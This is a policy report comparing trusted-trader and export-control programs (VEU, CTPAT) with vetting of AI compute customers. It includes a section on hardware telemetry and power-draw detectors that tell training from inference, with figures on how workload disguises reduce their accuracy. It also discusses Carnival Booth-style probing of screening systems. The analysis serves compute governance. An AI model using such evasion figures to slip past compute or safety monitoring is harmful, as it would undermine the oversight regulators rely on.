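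GAO recommended suspending the program in China until Commerce had an inspection agreement and written procedures. Commerce disagreed, saying that the 2004 understanding already covered every export-control inspection in China, and offered to show GAO the classified text. It said that general procedures for checking shipments existed and that officials would adapt the details to each company. It also said it was negotiating an addition to the understanding only because the End-User Statements were cumbersome.

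GAO accepted that the 2004 understanding might serve as a stopgap but kept its recommendation. The existing procedures were meant to confirm that a licensed machine was where it should be, while a VEU visit was supposed to examine the company's whole system of control. GAO had the better case, because Commerce was defending its right to make visits but had not yet made any under the program.

Commerce also asked GAO to stop calling the companies "trusted", because their status rested on rigorous screening rather than trust. GAO pointed out that Commerce officials had used the word themselves, including in testimony to Congress that April.

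Commerce reached an agreement with China in January 2009 and announced full implementation of the program on 13 January, a week before President Bush left office. Export Law Blog reported that an American official had doubted China would make concessions before then. GAO later reported that Commerce had begun on-site reviews. The agreement is classified, so outsiders can't tell how much notice inspectors must give or what they may see.

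A program for compute customers would face the same obstacle abroad, because a customer's government may forbid inspections that the customer has agreed to.

### Why so few companies joined

Commerce hoped that a second group of five companies would raise the program's share to 40 percent of licensed trade with China. In the program's first nine months, however, only about 6 percent of chipmaking equipment exports to China traveled under VEU status, and the rest went under licenses. By June 2008, only one of the three companies approved for such equipment had received any under the program. Exporters had even obtained three new licenses for goods they could have shipped without one.

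One of the companies explained to GAO that it was still upgrading its administrative systems, and another blamed an economic slowdown in its industry. A third said some suppliers preferred their existing licenses to the trouble of getting an End-User Statement.

Exporters had raised other doubts before the program started. BIS received 57 comments on the draft rule, which also tightened controls on goods for the Chinese military. Several exporters disliked having a public list because it would show competitors who their customers were. BIS answered that many of these customers already bought from several American companies, all of which would benefit. Others feared that a failed application would work as an informal blacklisting, so BIS wrote into the rule that rejection would not trigger any new license requirement. Commenters also predicted that Chinese companies would be unwilling to submit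 to American jurisdiction, or that their government would discourage them from applying. China's request for a halt to approvals soon confirmed part of that last prediction.

The program was most useful to large factories that bought often from many American suppliers and already kept detailed records. Few companies in China fit that description and could also show that they did only civilian work. Small buyers could keep using licenses.

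BIS had also expected the program to free its licensing staff to examine unfamiliar customers more closely, which is the usual argument for trusted status. But the head of its technology evaluation office told GAO that license applications were rising every year, so any time saved might only allow BIS to maintain its existing level of scrutiny.

### From a convenience to a necessity

VEU status became far more valuable after October 2022, when BIS restricted exports of chipmaking equipment for certain kinds of chip production in China. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan had plants there that depended on American tools. Even in 2008, GAO described chipmaking as a process of more than 250 steps that took about two months, so a plant waiting for a license to replace a part could lose a lot of output.

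In 2023 the Biden administration expanded the program for these manufacturers, letting them import most American goods, software and technology for making chips in China without individual licenses. Validated End-User status, which had once saved paperwork, now protected their factories from controls that could have disrupted normal operations.

BIS soon began to shorten the list. In December 2024 it removed some companies in the same rule that added others to the Entity List, according to Holland & Knight (2024). On 29 August 2025 it announced the end of the arrangement for foreign-owned chip plants. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole* (2025) calls the program a "Biden-era loophole", although it began under the Bush administration and the Biden administration only expanded it.

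The committee removed Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiaries from the Validated End-User list, along with a plant in Dalian that still bore Intel's name. SK Hynix had bought that plant earlier in the year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. The companies had 120 days to prepare, until 31 December 2025. TSMC said its Nanjing plant would lose the status on the same date.

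The main reason BIS gave was fairness to competitors. It argued that because no American-owned chip plant in China had the privilege, no foreign-owned plant should have it either. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole* (2025) reported that BIS planned to license what the existing plants needed to keep operating but did not intend to license their expansion.

### The annual licenses

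The plants could keep operating under annual licenses from the United States. Samsung and SK Hynix received licenses to bring equipment into China during 2026, according to Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China*. TSMC received one for Nanjing. TSMC said in a statement to Reuters, reproduced by SoylentNews, that the license let its suppliers deliver controlled items "without the need for individual vendor licenses".

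For TSMC, the annual license works much like the old status, since one approval covers many suppliers. The main difference is that the license expires, so the government can withdraw permission by declining to renew, without the unwelcome step of revoking a license.

This uncertainty has not stopped the companies from investing. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reported in August that both were increasing equipment spending at their Chinese flash-memory plants through 2027. This may be because demand from AI data centers had made older memory chips attractive again. The companies may also have wanted to install the tools while they could still get them.

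### Status that depends on policy

Under customs law, a company generally loses trusted status because of something it did, such as letting its security lapse or lying on its application. The chip plants lost theirs because a new administration had a different view of what foreign companies should be able to do in China. Better records or tighter security would not have helped them, because BIS objected to the privilege itself.

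There is a reasonable defense of this. Export controls exist to serve foreign policy, and Washington's view of chipmaking in China had changed greatly since 2007. If officials could withdraw a status only after proving misconduct, they would probably grant it to fewer companies. BIS also gave the plants four months' notice and then licensed them to keep operating.

A status that can be withdrawn for political reasons is worth less to an applicant, because the company pays for the compliance system, record-keeping and inspections at the start and recovers the cost over years of easier trade. The voting rule increases the risk, because three departments that change their minds can outvote the fourth. A pre-verified compute customer would face the same risk. It could probably finish a four-month training run even if policy changed, provided it got as much notice as the chip plants, but it would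 be unwise to build a ten-year business on the status without some promise about how it could end.

### Data centers as validated end-users

In October 2024 BIS applied the idea to AI chips. Data center operators could apply for VEU status if they were in a country where advanced chips needed a license, unless that country was under a US arms embargo, as China was. An approved operator could receive the chips and other controlled equipment it needed without a separate license for each order.

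The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) sets out a much longer application than the one for factories. The operator had to describe its physical security, computer security, network and suppliers, and explain how much computing power each intended use required. It also had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented this. The operator's government had to give the United States assurances that the technology would be safe, which might have avoided the kind of dispute that delayed inspections in China.

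BIS would set conditions for each operator. It could, for example, require the operator to keep out anyone working for a company on the Entity List, or to limit the computing power it supplied to customers from countries of concern. BIS did not yet treat renting out a chip as an export, but it could make limits on renting a condition of receiving the chip. Twice a year, the operator had to report which chips it held, who its customers were and how they were using the chips.

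Suppose a Brazilian drug company rented chips from a validated data center in Abu Dhabi. The operator would check the company and include it in the next report, and BIS could object. But the drug company would gain no status of its own, so if it moved to a data center in Riyadh, the operator there would have to repeat the check. In that respect the scheme resembled the gold card once proposed for exporters.

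### Universal and national status

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 went much further, setting up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. The United States and a group of close allies had easy access, arms-embargoed countries had almost none, and all other countries faced limits. The rule also split the data-center status into universal and national versions. A company based in the United States or an allied country could seek universal status and, once approved, build data centers in most of the world. National status covered data centers in a particular country, and operators based outside the allied group could seek it if their government had an arrangement with the US government.

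Smaller buyers could get chips under an exception that let exporters send any one recipient chips with a total processing performance of up to 26.9 million a year, according to the trade-law firm Barnes Richardson. That is about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100s, so mainly large operators would have needed VEU status.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* allowed holders of universal status to place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American holders also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An operator with 100,000 identical chips could therefore have placed 25,000 outside the allied group, but it would have needed to spread them across at least four countries, with no more than 7,000 in each.

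The security conditions were strict:

- The data center had to meet the US government's standard for its own most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year.
- The rooms holding the servers could have no windows. The site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.
- The operator had to store the weights of the most advanced models, the numbers that make up a trained model, on machines that held no other organization's data. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them, so that nobody could copy the weights out gradually.
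- The operator had to vet staff with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the government or military of China or another embargoed country.
- Neither the operator nor its parent companies could have ties to those countries' military or intelligence services, and it had to report almost all investment from them.
- Chips had to travel under a shipment security plan, with validated carriers, an unbroken chain of custody and protection against tampering, rather like secure air cargo.

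The limits on remote customers depended on what they were doing. An operator needed BIS's permission to rent machines to any company based outside the allied group for training the most advanced models. It could still rent machines to such a company for running a finished model, or give it access to a model through an online interface. The rule was meant to keep the capacity to create leading models in a few countries while letting customers elsewhere use them. To follow it, an operator would have had to distinguish training from ordinary use on machines that its customers controlled.

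Operators had to account for their chips every February and August, including those lost, broken or resold. They also had to monitor their own customers and tell BIS if they failed to meet any condition.

### What is still in force

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. But BIS left the text in the regulations. The conditions for universal and national status were still there in late August 2026, so a reader who consulted only the official code could have taken them for current law. BIS abolished the data-center scheme in its November 2026 rule on remote access.

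BIS had promised to publish the name and location of every data center it approved. It is unclear whether any operator obtained the status before the scheme ended. An operator that began work on the universal or national conditions in January 2025 had four months before the government abandoned them, which is hardly enough time to build a data center.

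## Why firms join, and whether trusted status improves security

Few factories sought Validated End-User status until export controls made it hard to operate without the status. CTPAT has attracted almost 11,000 members, although a company can import legally without joining. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has supported several large surveys of why companies join and whether they think membership pays, but these surveys provide much less evidence on whether cargo has become safer.

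### What members said they paid and gained

The University of Virginia surveyed program members for CBP between January and April 2007. Diop and Hartman (2007), in *Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism Cost/Benefit Survey*, report that 1,756 of the roughly 6,000 certified companies invited completed the questionnaire. Just over half of the respondents were importers. The rest were carriers, service providers and foreign manufacturers, in roughly the same proportions as in the program.

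Importers joined mainly to avoid supply chain disruptions and reduce inspections. About 35 percent said CBP inspected their cargo less often after they joined, and they estimated an average drop of about half. 44 percent noticed no change, and 7 percent reported more inspections. Some of those who noticed no change may have benefited, because CBP's examination rate for all cargo rose from 8.7 percent in 2002 to 21.6 percent in 2006. But a company can't easily know how often CBP would have inspected its cargo if it hadn't joined.

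The most common expense was physical security, such as fences, cameras and lighting. Companies that estimated its cost spent an average of $38,471, though a few heavy spenders probably pulled that figure up. Importers' average total yearly spending on supply-chain security rose from $35,006 in the year before joining to $66,353 in 2005, but the median, which heavy spenders affect much less, rose only from $2,000 to $10,000.

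A third of companies said the benefits outweighed the costs, and a quarter thought they were about equal. Another 26 percent said it was too early to tell, and the remaining 17 percent or so presumably thought the costs were greater. Even so, 92 percent had never considered leaving. The University of Virginia (2007) reported that the program was working well, but this finding reflected members' satisfaction rather than security.

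The university repeated the survey in 2010 and received 3,901 replies from 8,166 members. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Balancing Supply Chain Security and Economic Efficiency*, a 2014 brochure, gives the main results. Thirty percent of companies certified for less than a year saw a net benefit, compared with 48 percent of those certified for more than five years. The share also rose with revenue, from 37 percent of companies with less than $10 million to 56 percent of those with more than $10 billion.

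The brochure omits some less favorable results. Noatum Logistics' *C-TPAT Executive Summary* (2021) quotes a 2011 report on members' costs and savings, which is probably the full account of the same survey. According to that report, savings offset costs "in only a minority of cases". Many respondents had not seen the faster border crossings or less frequent inspections they expected.

Noatum, which sells help with joining, gives a more hopeful estimate. Using a median import shipment value of $37,000, it estimates that clearing customs one day sooner is worth $101.37 per container. That is $37,000 divided by 365, which assumes the importer could earn 100 percent a year on the money tied up in the goods. At a more realistic 10 percent, the day is worth about $10. An importer that spent an extra $8,000 a year on security would then have to save a day on nearly 800 containers a year to recover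 the money through faster clearance alone. It might also save on inspection fees and avoid late deliveries, which could be worth much more.

In a 2021 study by the consultancy CT Strategies and the University of Houston, 51 percent of respondents thought the benefits outweighed the costs, up from 33 percent in 2007 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *CTPAT Members See Benefits but Seek Improvements, Study Finds*). Some of the increase may reflect longer experience, since a quarter of the 2007 respondents had felt unable to judge. The share that had never considered leaving fell to 83 percent (CT Strategies, 2021). *Assessment of Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) Program* (Gina, Farrelly and colleagues, 2021) lists relief from examinations among the benefits that members still had not seen.

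### Faster clearance, customers' demands and fear of being left out

Many companies stay in CTPAT even though only a third of them thought it was clearly worth the cost. For some, faster clearance is valuable. ASIS International's *Moving Cargo Securely* (2010) describes a factory in Mexico that used to stop production at 2:15 each afternoon so that its goods could cross the US border by 6. After it gained access to the faster lanes, it could run until 5, according to a consultant who advises companies on the program. But only 39 percent of respondents in a University of Virginia survey had seen shorter border times.

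Pressure from customers was more widespread. In 2007, 63 percent of non-importer members said their customers required them to be certified. The figure was 72 percent for carriers and 36 percent for foreign manufacturers. Membership seems mainly to have protected these companies' existing business, since 69 percent reported no change in their number of customers and only 17 percent reported an increase. CBP had intended importers to put this kind of pressure on their suppliers, so the program seems to have been spreading as planned, but this isn't evidence that the suppliers gained much from joining.

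Companies may also join because they fear being the only one that hasn't. *Why Adopt a Standard Early When There Are No Economic Benefits?* (Ni, Melnyk and colleagues, 2016) describes how a voluntary government standard can become "quasi-mandatory". Seven large companies, including Ford, General Motors and Target, joined CTPAT in December 2001, a month after it was announced. Their membership gave the program credibility, and others followed. Once enough companies have joined, a manager no longer needs to justify the expense, because customers and competitors regard certification as normal. Half of the non-importers in the 2007 survey had joined without preparing a business case, which fits this account.

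*The Case of the C-TPAT Border Security Initiative* (Melnyk, Ritchie and Calantone, 2013) found that large firms typically join such programs early. Small firms may have more trouble joining. FreightWaves' *Small firms fail to see benefits of joining C-TPAT* reports that an organization called Trade Bridge emailed about 8,000 questionnaires and received just over 100 replies. Of the companies that replied, 37 percent said they lacked the time or money to apply, and more than half said nobody had invited them. With so few replies, these percentages are weak evidence, but they agree with the 2010 finding that larger members were more likely to see a net benefit. Large AI companies might likewise join a compute program while small ones stay out.

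### Effects on trade and profits

Trade records are a better test of whether clearance is faster than members' opinions are. *Trust No One* uses every Mexican import and export transaction from 2009 to 2014 to study Mexico's authorised economic operator program. It applies difference-in-differences, which compares how certified firms changed with how other firms changed over the same period. Certified firms had fewer physical inspections, cleared customs faster and exported more. Corcuera Santamaria (2017) presented estimates made by the same method and added that the extra exports did not come at the expense of uncertified exporters.

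The benefit may depend on where a firm sells. *VIP Pass to Markets* (2024) uses data on French firms from 2008 to 2018 and finds that certification raised trade only where the destination country had non-tariff measures, such as product standards. This suggests certified firms save mainly on paperwork and checks. *Analyzing the Impact of the Authorized Economic Operator (AEO) Program in Indonesia* (2024) finds that certified firms' imports increased, though Irfan, who wrote it, works for the customs agency.

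Difference-in-differences removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as their size when the study began. It works less well if firms seek certification because they already plan to expand, since some of their later growth would have happened anyway.

Evidence on how CTPAT affects a company's wider performance is less clear. Ritchie and Melnyk (2012), in *The impact of emerging institutional norms on adoption timing decisions*, found that the benefit of investing heavily in the program depended on when an importer joined. According to Ni and colleagues, late joiners earned the highest returns. These companies could learn from earlier members' mistakes and hire consultants who already knew the process.

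Ni and colleagues also analyzed 251 importers from the 2007 survey. Those that valued industry-wide benefits tended to rate their overall experience higher, while the link with faster clearance was too weak to support a conclusion. But the rating scale gave "too early to tell" the lowest score, below the answer that costs outweighed benefits, so a new member with no complaints counted as less satisfied than one that thought it was losing money.

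### Whether members are safer because they joined

These studies measure trade, costs and opinions rather than smuggling. Even if CBP found less contraband in members' cargo, this would not prove that the program had made the cargo safer, because careful companies are more likely to join, which researchers call selection. Half of the companies in the 2007 survey had met most or nearly all of CTPAT's criteria before they applied.

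Selection does not matter when CBP is deciding whose cargo to inspect, because it only needs to know that members are less risky, whatever the reason. But to claim that CTPAT improves security, CBP has to show that companies became safer by joining.

CBP's seizure figures partly reflect which cargo it inspects, so to compare the risks of members' and non-members' cargo, it would have to inspect random samples of both at the same rate. CBP's 2003 data showed that certified importers were seven times less likely to be targeted for inspection, according to the Singapore research institute RSIS (2007).

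To measure the program's effect, CBP would also need to control who joined and when. It could take 1,000 qualified applicants and choose by lottery which half to admit immediately and which half to admit 18 months later. During those 18 months, it would inspect random samples of both groups' cargo at the same rate. All the companies would have wanted to join, so any lasting difference between the groups would probably come from the program.

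Such a trial would have to be large. If one container in 1,000 holds drugs and membership cuts that to one in 2,000, CBP would have to open roughly 47,000 containers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Terrorist bombs are so much rarer that no realistic sample would be enough. To test for those, officials could instead send harmless dummy devices through both groups' supply chains and count how many reached the port.

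Some indirect evidence suggests that joining changed what companies did. Only 34 percent had used high-security container seals before adopting CTPAT's criteria. The median importer also spent more on security after joining, as described above, though some of that increase might have happened anyway after the 2001 attacks. Sixty percent of companies had tested their own procedures, and nearly two-thirds of those found something to correct. That is encouraging, but the companies were reporting on themselves in a survey commissioned by the agency that certifies them.

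### When a trusted tier catches more attackers

A trusted tier could help even if it made no company any safer, because customs can move inspections from low-risk cargo to the rest. This works only if most attackers stay outside the tier.

Suppose trusted companies send a share s of all shipments. Customs inspects a fraction rT of their shipments and a fraction rU of everyone else's. It can afford a fixed number of inspections, so without a trusted tier it would inspect everyone at the average rate:

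s × rT + (1 − s) × rU

Now suppose an attacker has a probability q of gaining trusted status, by passing the vetting, bribing a member's employee or stealing a member's identity. The chance that customs inspects the attacker's shipment is:

q × rT + (1 − q) × rU

The difference between the two is (s − q) × (rU − rT). Customs inspects trusted companies less, so rU is larger than rT. The tier beats uniform inspection only if q is smaller than s, meaning that an attacker is less likely to have trusted status than an ordinary shipment is.

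According to the 2014 brochure, CTPAT members handled 54.1 percent of US imports, so 50 percent is a realistic value for s. The inspection rates below are invented, and each pair averages 5 percent.

| Attacker's chance of gaining trusted status (q) | Chance of inspection if the rates are 1% for members and 9% for others | Chance of inspection if the rates are 4% for members and 6% for others |
|---|---|---|
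| 0% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 70% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| 100% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

If attackers gain the status 20 percent of the time, the wider gap in inspection rates raises their chance of inspection from 5 percent to 7.4 percent. If they gain it 70 percent of the time, that chance falls to 3.4 percent. The narrower gap is safer if the vetting is poor, but it improves security less if the vetting is good.

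Keeping q below 50 percent may be harder than it seems, because q depends partly on how customs runs the program. A wider gap gives attackers more reason to seek trusted status, and ASIS International reported that smugglers did seek it. Customs could enlarge the tier by checking applicants less strictly, but that would probably raise q as well as s.

As the trusted tier grows, customs can also inspect a larger share of the cargo outside it. If customs inspects 5 percent of all cargo and 1 percent of members' cargo, it can inspect 5.4 percent of other cargo when the tier covers a tenth of shipments, 9 percent when it covers half, and 21 percent when it covers four-fifths. This gives both companies and attackers outside the tier more reason to join.

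The model rests on several assumptions:

- Every inspection costs the same and is equally likely to find what is hidden. In practice, an X-ray scan finds less than a full unloading.
- Attackers make the same number of attempts whatever the inspection rates are. If a 9 percent chance of inspection deters some of them, the tier does more good than the model suggests.
- Customs chooses at random within each group. Good intelligence about particular shipments could matter more than either rate.
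- Customs moves the inspections it saves to other cargo. If it cut members' rate to 1 percent but left everyone else's at 5 percent, an attacker with a 20 percent chance of trusted status would face only a 4.2 percent chance of inspection. The agency would save money, but security would get worse for any q above zero.

### If membership itself improves security

The calculation changes considerably if joining leads companies to adopt better controls. Suppose that, before cargo reaches customs, these controls stop a fraction m of attempts to use a member's shipments. If inspections always find the contraband, the chance of stopping an attack through a member is m + (1 − m) × rT.

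In the earlier example, attackers gain trusted status 70 percent of the time, and customs inspects 1 percent of members' shipments and 9 percent of everyone else's. If members' own controls stop none of the attempts made through them, the trusted tier does worse than uniform inspection. It breaks even if those controls stop about 2.3 percent. If they stop 10 percent, the overall chance of stopping an attacker is 10.3 percent, about twice the uniform rate. Customs inspects so little cargo that a modest improvement in companies' own security can outweigh a large cut in inspections.

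This is probably the best argument for CTPAT, and it makes the quality of site visits more important than the exact inspection rates. But the extra controls help only when an outsider or a corrupt employee is trying to use an honest company, because a smuggler who owns the company will not enforce them. Also, only improvements caused by the program count in its favor, and companies that already met most of the criteria had less to improve.

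### The Carnival Booth argument

So far the attacker has had only one chance to gain trusted status. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) pointed out in *Carnival Booth* that a group could try several people and then use whoever got through. Their paper was about the Computer-Assisted Passenger Screening system, which used profiles to select airline passengers for closer searches.

Chakrabarti and Strauss described how a terrorist cell could defeat passenger profiling. The cell first sends its members on ordinary flights without weapons, which carries little risk because a search would find nothing. It drops anyone who is picked out for a closer search, and for the real attack it uses someone who has repeatedly passed with only the standard check. Chakrabarti and Strauss concluded from statistical analysis and computer simulations that profiling made the system less secure than random searches.

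With the same numbers, this could defeat a trusted tier using only a few recruits. Suppose each recruit has a 20 percent chance of gaining trusted status, independently of the others. A cell with five recruits then has a 67 percent chance that at least one will succeed. If inspection rates are 1 percent for trusted people and 9 percent for everyone else, the person the cell sends would face an average inspection chance of 3.6 percent, compared with 7.4 percent for a lone attacker and 5 percent under uniform inspection. Four recruits would be enough to bring the cell's average below 5 percent.

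Programs such as CTPAT and PreCheck make one part of this easier because they tell members when they have trusted status, so nobody needs to take a practice trip to find out. But applying is riskier than taking a flight. Applicants have to hand over documents or fingerprints that investigators can use later, and a group of linked applicants might attract attention. Their chances of approval would also not be independent, since a record that disqualifies one recruit may lead officials to the others.

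The usual reply is that customs or airport staff should keep checking some trusted people at random. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random*, a letter about airport security, suggests that staff could choose whom to check by rolling a pair of dice at the checkpoint, and could combine these random checks with risk-based ones. A recruit can't learn to predict the dice through practice, so one who has passed ten times might still be searched on the eleventh.

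Random checks limit the damage only as far as the agency is willing to inspect trusted members. Raising their inspection rate from 1 to 3 percent within the same budget would mean cutting everyone else's from 9 to 7 percent. The cell's chance of inspection would rise from 3.6 to 4.3 percent, while the lone attacker's would fall from 7.4 to 6.2 percent. An agency that worries mainly about organized groups should accept that tradeoff.

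Random checks also work much better against repeated smuggling than against a single bomb. If inspectors randomly check 1 percent of shipments, a trusted company that sends 100 illegal ones has a 63 percent chance of at least one inspection. At 3 percent, that chance rises to 95 percent, but an attacker who needs to succeed only once would still get through 97 times out of 100.

The benefits CBP offers members may weaken this protection. Its 2014 brochure lists "possible exemption from Stratified Exams", which appear to be inspections of samples drawn from different categories of cargo. If CBP exempts members from random sampling, it loses the one check that a smuggler with trusted status can't plan around, and some of the best data for judging whether members are safer.

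## Where renting compute differs from shipping cargo

Most of the programs described so far cover physical goods, which an officer can stop and open along the route. A compute customer sends code and data, and receives results, over a network. This makes vetting less informative in several respects, although large compute customers are in some ways easier to supervise than shippers.

### What a provider can observe

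A customs officer can X-ray a shipping container to see roughly what is in it, and open it if the image is unclear. A compute provider usually can't inspect a customer's workload, even roughly, because the code, data and models are trade secrets, the contract normally stops the provider from reading them, and encryption may make reading them impossible. A compute program could therefore lack the inspections that cargo programs can still use to catch dishonest members.

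But even without reading anything, a provider knows how many chips the customer has and for how long, how much power the chips draw, and how much data moves in and out. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) considers whether providers could verify customers' identities, classify their workloads and account for the compute they use. Several experiments in 2026 tested workload classification, mainly whether training a model can be distinguished from inference, which means running a finished one.

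Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second from the chips, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then disguised the training in twenty ways and tested the software on each disguise without first giving it examples of that disguise. Accuracy averaged 92 percent but fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest cases.

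False alarms would be a problem even if customers did not disguise their work. The software wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the runs that were not training. Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs that the customers did not declare. At the rates measured on undisguised work, the provider would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag about 300 other jobs, so about three out of four flags would be wrong.

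A tenant can't easily falsify these readings because the provider controls the machine, but a dishonest provider could. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings. They also tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. A detector that had not seen the most effective disguise caught it only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule aimed at that disguise raised the rate to at least 98 percent.

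Another approach is to compare a chip's activity with what its user declared, much as customs compares cargo with its declaration. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current an H200 GPU drew while idle and during inference, and fitted a statistical model to those recordings alone. The resulting monitor scored later stretches of current by how unusual they were and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive stretches passed a threshold. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, if the original recordings include training, the monitor can miss later training without any sign that it is failing.

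A government might also monitor a whole data center through its power meter. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for that rhythm in simulated data. Using five-minute samples, they detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of samples, but a day of monitoring caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 percent. Other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector.

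These results are encouraging, but none of the experiments used a cluster as large as one a large customer would rent. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, and Kimpson used one chip and a very small model. A more basic limit is that many of the customers a government would want to vet are renting chips to train models, so the provider would learn nothing new from a detector that reports training.

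### When the danger is the customer's own aim

Cargo programs mostly look for things hidden in honest shipments, such as a bomb in a printer or cocaine among furniture. An honest factory wants to keep these things out as much as the government does, so it makes sense to certify the factory's own controls. With compute, the harm may lie in the project the customer rented the chips for. In that case there is no foreign object to find, and the customer's good security protects the harmful project.

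A customer's aim can also change after approval. A security firm might pass every check and train a model that finds flaws in its clients' software, then start using the model to break into other companies. The compute provider probably couldn't detect the change from power use, because the chips would draw much the same power for both.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary, because models can do more when given more computing time per question and because fine-tuning existing models is becoming more powerful. A government that vets only the customers who want to train large models, on the theory that training creates the dangerous capability, could therefore miss customers who pose similar risks.

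The November 2026 rule on remote access is a small test of whether officials can police what rented computing power is used for. Data centers may serve Chinese companies without a license if the computing power goes only to a "commercial recommender system", which WilmerHale describes as a tool that ranks, filters or suggests products or content but does not generate content. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A newsletter article, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, points out that the operator of the two largest data centers in Johor, Malaysia, earns 69 percent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably TikTok's owner ByteDance. The exemption would cover using chips to choose which video to show next, but not using the same chips to run a chatbot.

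It is unclear how BIS would check which of the two was running. The detectors described above separate training from inference, but both of these are inference. Rahman and Tajdari mention a method that identifies kinds of inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, but it adds at least 1,200 percent to the running time, so no commercial provider would leave it on.

It is hard to know what a customer will do with rented compute, but export control has always had this problem. A validated chip factory in China could have made chips for phones or for missiles, so BIS relied on vetting the factory's owners and reviewing the factory later. The remote-access rule likewise depends mainly on who owns the customer, which is easier to establish than what the customer intends.

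This reply works for customers whom a government distrusts because of who they are, but it helps much less with a genuine company that has acceptable owners and plans to misuse the compute. Purpose therefore seems the hardest difference to overcome.

### Access that changes hands in minutes

A smuggler who abuses a trusted shipper's name still has to get goods onto a truck, but a compute customer can pass on its access by sharing a password, and a thief can steal that password. Companies also resell computing time as an ordinary business, and their buyers may sell it again.

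By 2024, brokers were arranging for Chinese customers to rent servers abroad. *בסין משתמשים בשבבי אנבידיה למרות סנקציות שהטיל הבית הלבן*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports that a former bitcoin miner placed more than 300 servers with Nvidia H100 chips in a data center in Brisbane, Australia, and that three weeks later a company in Beijing was using them. The contracts on his platform identified each party only by a string of letters and numbers, and he said even he might not know who the buyer was. A former employee of a Shanghai startup said Amazon had refused to rent to the firm, which then found over 400 servers in California through a decentralized service.

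The largest Chinese companies have rented more openly:

- Alibaba and ByteDance moved some training of their latest models to data centers in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere, using chips that they could not import. The Financial Times reported this, according to Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*.
- A Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance called Spring rented 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway from the British company Nscale. The deal came to light through Nscale's filings for a stock-market listing (Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*).
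- ByteDance planned to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, a company founded in late 2023. Aolani told the Wall Street Journal that it had about $100 million of hardware, while the new cluster would cost around $2.5 billion (Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*).

ChinaTalk estimates that by November 2026 rented chips supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative, and its estimate of the overall share in April was much higher.

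US rules generally permitted these rentals at the time, so the rentals don't show that vetting failed. Spring's ownership was not hard to discover. Nscale's lender, the Australian bank Macquarie, knew of the connection to ByteDance, and Nscale hired an outside firm to investigate both companies. A program that required customers to disclose their ultimate owners would have caught this case, though probably not the anonymous contracts in Brisbane.

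Intermediaries who conceal their customers are a harder problem. The US Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk cites the case as evidence that Chinese firms get computing capacity through harmless-looking middlemen. BIS has begun to make buyers responsible for preventing this. Its conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), require the buyer to run rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

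Training a leading model takes thousands of connected chips, which offers some protection against resale and theft. A customer can lend out a few chips without anyone noticing, but a thief who tried to train such a model on a stolen account would soon run up a bill that the real customer would query. A customer that had agreed to lend its account would not report the use. It could also divide the work among several providers, and Rahman and Tajdari note that catching this depends on each provider recognizing training on its own machines.

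### No border post

A container shipped from Rotterdam to the United States has to pass through an American port, where customs can hold it. A programmer in Beijing can use a data center in Malaysia without passing through any such checkpoint, and the program's sponsor may govern neither place. Customers turned away by participating providers could go to a foreign provider that hasn't joined the program.

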